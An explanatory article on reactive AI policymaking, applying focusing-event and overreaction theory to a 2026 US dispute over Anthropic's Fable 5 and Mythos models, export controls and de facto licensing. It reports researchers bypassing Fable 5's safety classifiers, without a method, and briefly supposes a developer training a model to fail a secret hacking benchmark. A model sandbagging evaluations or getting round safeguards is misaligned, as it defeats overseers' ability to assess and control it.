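# Reactive government responses to new AI capabilities, and the case for rules made on principle

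## What reactive rulemaking and overreaction mean

Reactive rulemaking is making law or policy in response to a particular event. Typically, officials first neglect a risk, sometimes for years and against the advice of specialists. Then an event makes the risk vivid, such as a tanker running aground, a released offender killing a child, or a company unveiling a machine that can do something new. Legislators or ministers act, often quickly, and adopt a rule that fits that event. Most research on this pattern concerns disasters, crime and public health. This pattern became a pressing issue for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, when the US government responded to Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI company Anthropic.

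Models of this kind are called frontier models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced systems of the day. This definition sets no fixed level of ability, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 drops out once newer ones overtake it, and a law that relies on the term will eventually cover models with abilities its drafters never saw.

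### Salience and focusing events

Salience is the prominence of a risk in the minds of the public and of officials, and it can change independently of the size of the risk. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Trouble with Cases*, give the example of a person who has heard about a death from a rattlesnake bite. That person will probably overestimate how many people rattlesnakes kill compared with bee stings, because the news has made rattlesnakes more salient without making them more dangerous.

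A sudden rise in an issue's salience usually has a trigger. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for such a trigger in 1984, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) recount in *During Disaster*. Kingdon observed that statistics about a problem and evaluations of existing programmes often fail to get the government's attention. Problems need "a little push", which may come from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience.

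Thomas Birkland, who co-wrote *During Disaster*, defined this loose idea more precisely in 1997. He described a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same moment. An event can therefore qualify without hurting anyone, which matters for AI because the event may be a demonstration of what a model can do.

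The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell beforehand how much focal power an event will have. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also dominate the agenda, but they seldom change policy because the opposing camps fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 did not fit the definition, because experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded over months, and it had no geographical boundary. They add that the distinction is not sharp. When indicators of a problem accumulate fast enough, as case counts did in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, they affect government much as a sudden shock does. AI combines gradual indicators with sudden shocks. Test scores climb from one model to the next, and then a single release makes the public notice the accumulated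 change all at once.

### Overreaction and underreaction

In *Policy overreaction* (2012), the political scientist Moshe Maor defines a policy overreaction as a policy that imposes objective or perceived social costs without producing objective or perceived benefits that offset them. In everyday speech, "overreaction" means little more than a response the speaker dislikes. Maor wanted a term for policies that do "too much" or come "too soon", which the literature on policy success and failure had missed.

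The phrase "objective or perceived" allows a policy to be judged by its measured effects or by how people see them. Suppose a city closes a bridge for a month because a similar bridge elsewhere has collapsed. Engineers can estimate the chance of a second collapse, and economists can estimate the value of the hours that commuters lose. Even if these estimates show a clear net loss, residents who were afraid to cross may think the closure worthwhile, while shopkeepers on the far bank think it absurd. Maor accepts this consequence in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019), writing that an overreaction is "an objective fact and, at the same time, a matter of interpretation". People can therefore disagree about whether the government overreacted even when they agree on every figure, and those who agree that it did may have different losses in mind.

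Maor's definition also doesn't require panic or error, though the everyday word "overreaction" implies both. The 2012 article sorts overreactions by whether the triggering event was negative or positive, and by whether policymakers overestimated the information before them or estimated it accurately. So a government may overreact to good news, and it may judge a risk correctly and still adopt a policy that is too burdensome. Maor (2019) notes in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* that scholars have mostly treated over- and underreaction as unintended, but a government can also overreact on purpose.

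Underreaction is the opposite failing. *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (2014), also by Maor, describes it as a systematically slow or insufficient response to an increased risk or opportunity, or no response at all. One of the article's cases is the Swedish government's inaction after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Maor distinguishes governments that underestimate a growing risk from those that estimate it accurately but still fail to act because something inside or outside the organisation keeps the old policy in place. Better information helps a government that has misjudged the risk, but does little for one that knows the risk and lacks the legal power, the votes or the will to act.

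Both failings are forms of what Maor calls *Disproportionate policy response*, a mismatch between a policy's costs and benefits or between its ends and means. Maor draws on punctuated equilibrium theory, which holds that governments process information unevenly, ignoring it for long stretches and then giving it too much weight. If that is right, policy normally swings between underreaction and overreaction, and the neglect before an event and the haste after it have the same cause. A government can also make both errors at once, by setting a strict rule for the part of a risk that has just become vivid and none for the rest.

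Calling a policy disproportionate is, in this vocabulary, an empirical claim. In the essay collection *Policy Over- and Underreaction*, Maor treats disproportion as something to find and explain, and does not assume that a proportionate policy is always the right aim. Proving disproportion is hard because it requires comparing the policy with a proportionate response that nobody carried out.

### Timing, basis and wording

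A reactive law is not necessarily an overreaction, since a law may be worthwhile or wasteful whether it is passed before or after a disaster. Much of the confusion in debates about AI rules comes from treating three separate choices as one: when officials make a rule, what evidence they base it on, and how precisely they word it.

The simplest distinction is timing, since officials can act before an event or after it. In late 2023 the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI with reporting requirements for systems more advanced than any that existed at the time, which is about as early as a rule can come. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Rules made after an event can still be broad. A single spill brought about the Oil Pollution Act, which substantially changed US policy on preventing and responding to oil spills in general.

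A rule's basis is the set of cases its makers draw on to decide what it says. Schauer and Zeckhauser start from the observation that policies are general. A requirement that all officers stop every driver who exceeds a certain speed is a policy, while one officer's stop of one driver is a single action. Policymakers must therefore estimate the whole range of conduct a policy will cover. To ban phone use at the wheel, they need information that a single terrible crash cannot provide: how many drivers own a phone, how many use it while driving and in what way, how many accidents result, and how hands-free calls and text messages will affect these patterns.

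A case-driven rule is a general rule whose content comes from one or a few prominent incidents. Schauer and Zeckhauser call the practice of making such rules "case-driven ex ante rule-making", and they see the many American laws named after individuals as a sign that it is spreading. The best known is Megan's Law, which requires released sex offenders to register with local authorities. Such a law is *ex ante* (made beforehand) because it precedes the conduct it will govern, even though it follows the crime that inspired it. A legislature that copied a neighbour's law before any comparable crime at home would have acted early, but its rule would still be based on one case.

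By contrast, a principled framework is a set of aims, tests, powers and procedures that a government fixes in advance for a whole class of cases, including cases nobody has yet thought of. The term refers to when and on what basis the rules are made, not to how they are worded.

Principle-based regulation sets a broad duty and lets those it regulates decide how to meet it. Schuett and colleagues give the example "AI systems should be safe and secure". Rule-based regulation specifies in detail what people must or must not do. Their example of this is a requirement that developers fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. These are two ends of a spectrum. Broad duties adapt more easily and detailed rules are easier to enforce, so the best point on the spectrum can differ between requirements and change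 over time.

A principled framework need not consist of broad principles, because a detailed rule can have a thoroughly general basis. A speed limit of 40 miles per hour on Main Street, for example, leaves nothing to interpretation. To choose that number, the authority has to weigh costs and benefits across the full range of drivers. As Schauer and Zeckhauser point out, the right number is neither the one that would suit the worst driver nor the one that would suit the best.

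The Sherman Act, the founding statute of US antitrust law, shows the reverse. It forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce", which could cover almost any business agreement. Congress left the courts to decide what those words meant. As Schauer describes in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), judges interpreted the Act case by case as a ban on price-fixing, tying arrangements (where a seller makes the purchase of one product a condition of buying another) and other practices. A duty on AI developers to "be safe" could develop the same way. If the law gave the regulator no tests and no procedure, officials would decide about each model as it appeared, with the latest incident fresh in their minds.

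A rule's precision does not determine how strict it is either. Schauer points out that other considerations can override a precise rule, and that a vague standard can be absolute, as Kant's categorical imperative is. An AI law written in broad terms can therefore still be strict.

A principled framework for AI may therefore contain some very exact parts. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, at which a model becomes subject to stated duties or limits. A compute threshold applies such duties or limits based on the amount of computation used to train the model. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Where a government has not set such tests and powers, informal requirements may take their place. Developers may find that they need official approval to release a model even though no law requires it,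 which is known as de facto licensing.

### Why AI makes the problem sharp

Oil tankers change slowly, but a new AI model can have abilities that its predecessor of a few months earlier lacked, and research on the consequences takes longer than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers may have to decide about general-purpose AI before they have clear evidence of its capabilities and risks. A government that waits for the evidence risks what Maor calls underreaction, while one that acts on the first vivid case may end up with a case-driven rule about a model that is already out of date.

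Developers also learn what their systems can do before governments do. They hold most of the information about those systems, and commercial considerations make them reluctant to share how they build models and assess risks. This fits poorly with Birkland's account, in which officials and the public learn of an event together, as they do with a spill. An AI company may discover a dangerous ability in its own tests weeks before anyone outside hears of it, and can then choose when to disclose it and how to describe it. The developer therefore helps determine what the focusing event will be. Some jurisdictions have set up transparency and incident-reporting schemes to narrow this information gap, but these are too recent for anyone to know how well they work. Schuett and colleagues work on the assumption that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.

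AI poses a difficulty that tanker law did not, because the same model can write software, tutor a student, help a chemist and look for weaknesses in a bank's network. The event that draws attention will normally involve only one of these uses. A rule limited to that use may miss an equally serious danger in another field, but regulating the model as a whole will burden all its harmless uses. Responsibility is also divided, since banking, health and defence each have their own authorities.

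Some of these decisions are also hard to reverse. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Such releases may let more researchers study highly capable models, which would ease the shortage of evidence. But regulators cannot recall the copies, so a rule made after a release can cover only later models.

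## The US response to Mythos and Fable in 2026

In early 2026 the Trump administration opposed regulation of frontier models. By the end of June it was approving the release of specific models, without any new statute. At the start of June, officials had announced a voluntary procedure for testing models with dangerous hacking abilities. Ten days later, before the procedure was finished, they used a compulsory export power against Anthropic.

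### From deregulation to Executive Order 14409

Donald Trump campaigned on repealing President Biden's executive order on AI, which he called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation, as the Center for American Progress recalls in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. His administration revoked the order and then removed other Biden rules. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put model weights (a model's trained parameters) into a category of controlled exports. When the department wanted to restrict a model a year later, its control list had no category for one, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

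The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist, according to a Reuters report that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

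On April 7 Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview and gave it only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that a public release would endanger critical infrastructure. The announcement was a potential focusing event in Birkland's sense, and Anthropic chose its date and wording.

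In mid-April the White House wanted more government access to Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went there on April 17 for a meeting that officials called "productive and constructive". But when Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to the programme, for a total of roughly 120, the White House told the company that it opposed the plan, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, in a statement that appeared in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "Compute is not a constraint" and that talks with the government about further partners were continuing. The White House's objection was informal,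 with no public order behind it, and came more than a month before the administration announced any policy on who should have such models.

The administration was by then preparing the policy. In the last week of April the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met technology and security companies, and then their trade groups, to discuss Mythos and similar models. One idea was to have the Pentagon lead safety tests of any model that federal, state or local governments deploy. The administration seemed to be reconsidering safety measures it had "once shrugged off", according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). In late May the White House invited leading AI executives to watch Trump sign an executive order, then abruptly postponed the signing. Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs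 Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

Much of the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with defence against hackers. It gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian government systems, and to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches.

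Section 3, which concerns the models themselves, gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. A model that scores above a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

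The order's 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", though summaries often describe them as a review before public release. The public may therefore wait much longer than a month, because the partners' early access is added to the government's.

Section 3 of the order then provides that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on AI, had secured this point because he feared that licensing would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulator, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The clause only prevents officials from citing Section 3 as authority for a licence requirement. It leaves every statute unchanged, including the export control laws.

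The order also has no procedure for acting on alarming findings. Officials may study a covered model for 30 days, but the order sets no test for holding a model back, gives no official the job of deciding, and gives the developer no way to appeal. Its benchmark measures only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone designing a pathogen.

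Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated the order as a reversal, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), thought it kept the administration's permissive approach to AI development. The order's text better supports the law firm's reading, since it places duties only on the government, not on developers.

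### Fable 5 and the directive of June 12

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, and released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. The public version's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block answers to requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set them cautiously, so they also blocked many harmless requests.

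Accounts differ on whether the US government had agreed to the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had worked beforehand with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic made the weaker claim that the company gave notice several times and officials did not object. By contrast, several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told Anthropic to regard this release as the first test case for the new executive order.

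Both accounts can be true because the framework that would have settled what counted as notice, review or approval was not due for another seven weeks. Without it, Anthropic could take silence as consent while officials believed they had set expectations.

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials treated the finding as a threat to national security, though Anthropic considered it minor. At least five other companies called senior officials that night and the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's side, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. The formal letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users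 had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., about a day after Amazon's first call.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic must obtain an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model. The requirement covered every destination and every "foreign person" anywhere, and would last "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

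Lutnick's order in principle allowed Anthropic to keep serving US citizens and permanent residents while it applied for licences to serve everyone else. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give access to an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, just as it did for a customer in Delhi, even if the engineer worked for Anthropic.

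Many people also use models through other companies' software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warned clients that sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents might be unintentionally passing requests from foreign employees to the restricted models. Facing possible criminal penalties for mistakes, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

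### The legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company, privately, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the delay of publishing a draft rule and taking comments, as Alan Rozenshtein explained in Lawfare. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the government had applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

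Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Administration Regulations, covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this second power before. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that the first provision was an odd choice, because it covers only a handful of countries, while the order applied to nationals of every country, including allies.

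A more basic question is whether someone who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received an export at all. The essay examines this question for foreign nationals inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user receives neither, because the weights stay on a server and the user gets only text. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

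Commerce could reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this, so it could not easily deny that access can leak technology. The essay responds with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that computers run, which is translated from the source code programmers write. A determined engineer can work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat session one.

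Rozenshtein was more generous to the government. He thought the directive, unlike the earlier blacklisting of Anthropic, had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". He also suggested that individual answers from a model might count as controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not rely on that theory.

On June 18, House members wrote to Lutnick about the scope and basis of the action (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026, published by Rep. Liccardo's office). The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

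### What each side said

Several officials gave the administration's reasons piecemeal over about five weeks. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick named a danger but, as the *Harvard Law Review* essay observes, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Fear of Chinese access may have had a more specific source. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the decision to a report that an organisation had gained access to Mythos, though Semafor could not establish which organisation or how.

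On the day of the directive, an administration official gave Axios a different reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

Sacks gave a third account on X the next day, which Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarised. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the flaw, and that Amodei had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. He wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly and hoped to see Fable back on general release as soon as possible. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of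 pleading with Anthropic had failed. Another senior official, speaking to Fox Business, accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and cited a loss of trust.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the most formal explanation in July, in testimony before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, Kessler answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Pressed on who had done this analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

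Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy. A hole in the safeguards needs a patch. Unprepared government systems need time, and a patch to Fable would not make them safer. Fear of foreign spies could justify restricting access by nationality, although Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries. As for damaged trust, one source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested in Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026) that an "attitude fix" might resolve the matter. Kessler's account is the hardest to reconcile with the others, because an official had told Axios on June 12 that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. CAISI may have assessed that claim in the hours before the letter went out, but if it did, the government has not released the result.

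Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complied with it. The company objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts, and that this order did not meet those standards. On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration in an open letter to lift the restrictions.

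The two sides still give conflicting accounts of Friday's calls. Sacks said that Amodei refused to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused a fix and received no details, only a request to pull the model within 90 minutes. Both sides agree that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable and that Anthropic left it running until the letter arrived.

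### How the controls ended

Three senior members of Anthropic's technical staff were due at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, and the company's experts were in touch with officials almost every day. The government made its first concession on June 26. In a second letter, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported. Fable 5, the public version, remained restricted even though it had more safeguards. Allowing approved users to have the less safeguarded version first suggests that officials had come to care most about who was using the model.

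Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on July 1. In a post on X, Lutnick cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models and wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

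The technical change was fairly small. Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the reported technique and put its success rate at over 99% in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The change also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, when the system passes the user's request to an older model. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI, which Kessler would later credit with the risk assessment, had no major objection to the original product.

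Anthropic has promised the government more than the executive order requested. The order asked developers for up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic's commitments cover any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and they have no 30-day limit. The company promised to give designated officials early access to these models and their safeguards, with its engineers working beside the government's evaluators. It also promised to report serious safeguard bypasses and misuse quickly, let officials see its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for government tests.

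The company also began to draft, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Under the proposal, a bypass scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools don't, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into a real attack, or is easy for others to obtain. No agreed scale existed on June 12, so officials and Anthropic's engineers had no shared way to settle whether Amazon's report described an emergency.

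### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and released it only to a small group of partners. The company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that OpenAI was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told the government who the participants were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" on social media, because OpenAI had planned an open launch. He told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 gets staggered release*, which cites The Information. The government's request reportedly followed concerns at the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had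 given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

OpenAI's delay was milder than Fable's 18 days offline. It lasted 12 days and took away no product that people already relied on. But OpenAI held back a finished model because officials asked it to, without a public quarrel or an export control letter.

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but declined to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Staff went through it with industry the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those at the review. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the administration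 had no plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of the review secret. A detailed test of hacking ability could show attackers which skills the government fears most, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them. Neither concern applies to the procedure, because the government could publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it without revealing any test questions.

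The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when the legal site Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions* by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress. Conner (2026) lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether a participating company may still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters particularly to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

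### The charge of de facto licensing

Within a day of the June directive, a person familiar with the events told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and predicted that companies would not cross the White House again. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, later argued at length that the system amounts to de facto licensing, and noted that experts across the political spectrum describe it the same way.

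Their reasoning starts from how licensing works: an authority decides which products need approval, grants or withholds it before release, and can punish anyone who goes ahead without it. By August the government had a version of each element. The NSA director decides in secret which models are covered. Review takes place before the developer's trusted partners get the model. The penalty is a letter like the one of June 12, which can take a product off the market in an evening. Officials have described the arrangement in similar terms. One told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. When Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked what would make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

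This arrangement lacks the protection that a licensing statute would normally give an applicant. A developer outside the process cannot look up the threshold, and the executive order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Conner worries about favouritism, since a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's in which the president's family had invested, or name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but the present secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

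Critics nearer the political right have focused on the use of export controls. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as a serial number on a crate, and that software has none. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy is now made through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement.

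Defenders answer that no law requires anyone to submit a model and that the order explicitly rules out licensing. They present the June 12 action as an exception that Anthropic brought on itself. They say the government spent hours trying persuasion, acted against only one company's models because no others had reached the level of Mythos, and lifted the controls in under three weeks once the company cooperated. An official told Axios that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases but rejected the idea that more regulation "equates to more national security". Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

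This defence is correct that Section 3 of the order authorises no licences, but Lutnick imposed a licence requirement ten days later under a different law. The claim that June 12 was exceptional became less persuasive after GPT-5.6. Officials may have been applying a consistent standard if that model also reached the Mythos bar, but the benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't check. The critics' evidence is also limited. It comes from two companies over about a month, and the public record contains no case in which the government permanently refused a release. A developer that delays a launch for 12 days because officials asked may simply be cooperating, as the order invites it to do. But OpenAI announced its limited preview two weeks after a competitor lost its best product overnight, so its choice is difficult to describe as voluntary.

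## How attention and alarm shift to a new danger

Political scientists and psychologists have studied reversals like the Trump administration's for decades, mostly in budgets, pollution and disasters. They describe two processes behind these reversals. Officials can deal with only a few problems at a time, and the ones they neglect grow. Members of the public who have no measurements of their own judge a danger by how much they hear about it and by who else seems worried.

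### Limited attention and institutional friction

A government receives far more signals than its officials can study. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, use this overload to explain the swings between neglect and overreaction that punctuated equilibrium theory describes. While officials deal with a few urgent matters, missed adjustments pile up on every other issue, and officials may overshoot when they turn to one of those issues. Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, point out that a government that responded to each signal promptly and in proportion would have no backlog, and so would not need to make a sudden large change.

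Officials may notice a problem and still not act on it. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, use "friction" to mean the difficulty of getting from a demand to a decision. In Congress, a hearing is easier to get than a vote, and one chamber's vote is easier to get than a law. Their example is Social Security, the US public pension, which Congress amended heavily in 1939. Over the next decade, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman asked for more changes, advisory commissions recommended reform, and committees held hearings, but Congress passed only two very minor adjustments. Members introduced 54 bills in 1941 but only 17 in 1943, as other matters took over. An expansion would even have raised money at once, because new contributors would pay in for years before they retired.

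In August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and covered far more people. Real spending on the programme had grown by 3% in the previous fiscal year. It grew by 25% in the next one and by 37% the year after.

Legislators in the 1940s knew about the pension problem and kept returning to it, but opponents could block each proposal at some stage between committee and the president's signature, so more information would not have helped much. Executive officials face fewer of these obstacles because they can issue an order or send a letter to one company without a vote, and in 2026 they acted first.

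### What budget figures show

Jones and Baumgartner's main evidence comes from public spending. Researchers calculated the annual inflation-adjusted percentage change in each category of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2000, then counted how often changes of each size occurred. Most changes were tiny, moderate changes were scarcer than one would expect, and a surprising number were enormous. Jones and colleagues note that earthquakes have a similar pattern, because friction holds two plates of the earth's crust together until the pressure makes them slip a long way at once.

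This pattern suggests that officials neglect programmes and then catch up. If they instead adjusted spending on every programme each year in proportion to all the news about it, each change would combine many independent influences, some favouring more spending and others less. The sum of such influences tends to follow a bell curve, in which moderate changes are common and huge ones almost never happen.

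Suppose a programme needs one more unit of money each year, but officials act only when the shortfall reaches ten units. Over a decade, spending stays flat for nine years and then jumps by ten units. It ends at the same level as if it had risen by one unit each year, but the decade contains no moderate changes.

Statisticians measure this pattern with kurtosis. For *n* yearly changes *x* with mean *μ*, it is

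k = [Σ(x − μ)⁴ / n] ÷ [Σ(x − μ)² / n]²

The fourth power gives great weight to values far from the mean, so a few large jumps raise kurtosis sharply. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, compared with about 8.1 for the imaginary programme with nine zeros and one ten.

Jones and colleagues applied such tests to 15 datasets with more than 305,000 observations, including congressional hearings, newspaper coverage, statutes, executive orders, elections and share prices. Every dataset had a taller peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, and the pattern was stronger in institutions where agreement is harder to reach. Baumgartner (2009) reports the same ranking of institutions within the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* that differences in budget patterns between countries correspond to differences in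 formal institutions.

The ranking is better evidence than the shape alone, because heavy tails have other causes. If researchers pool steady programmes with volatile ones, the combined chart will have a tall peak and long tails even if each programme's changes follow a bell curve. Wars and recessions also cause large changes in spending that may be proportionate to the events. Neither readily explains why the pattern grows stronger as agreement becomes harder to reach.

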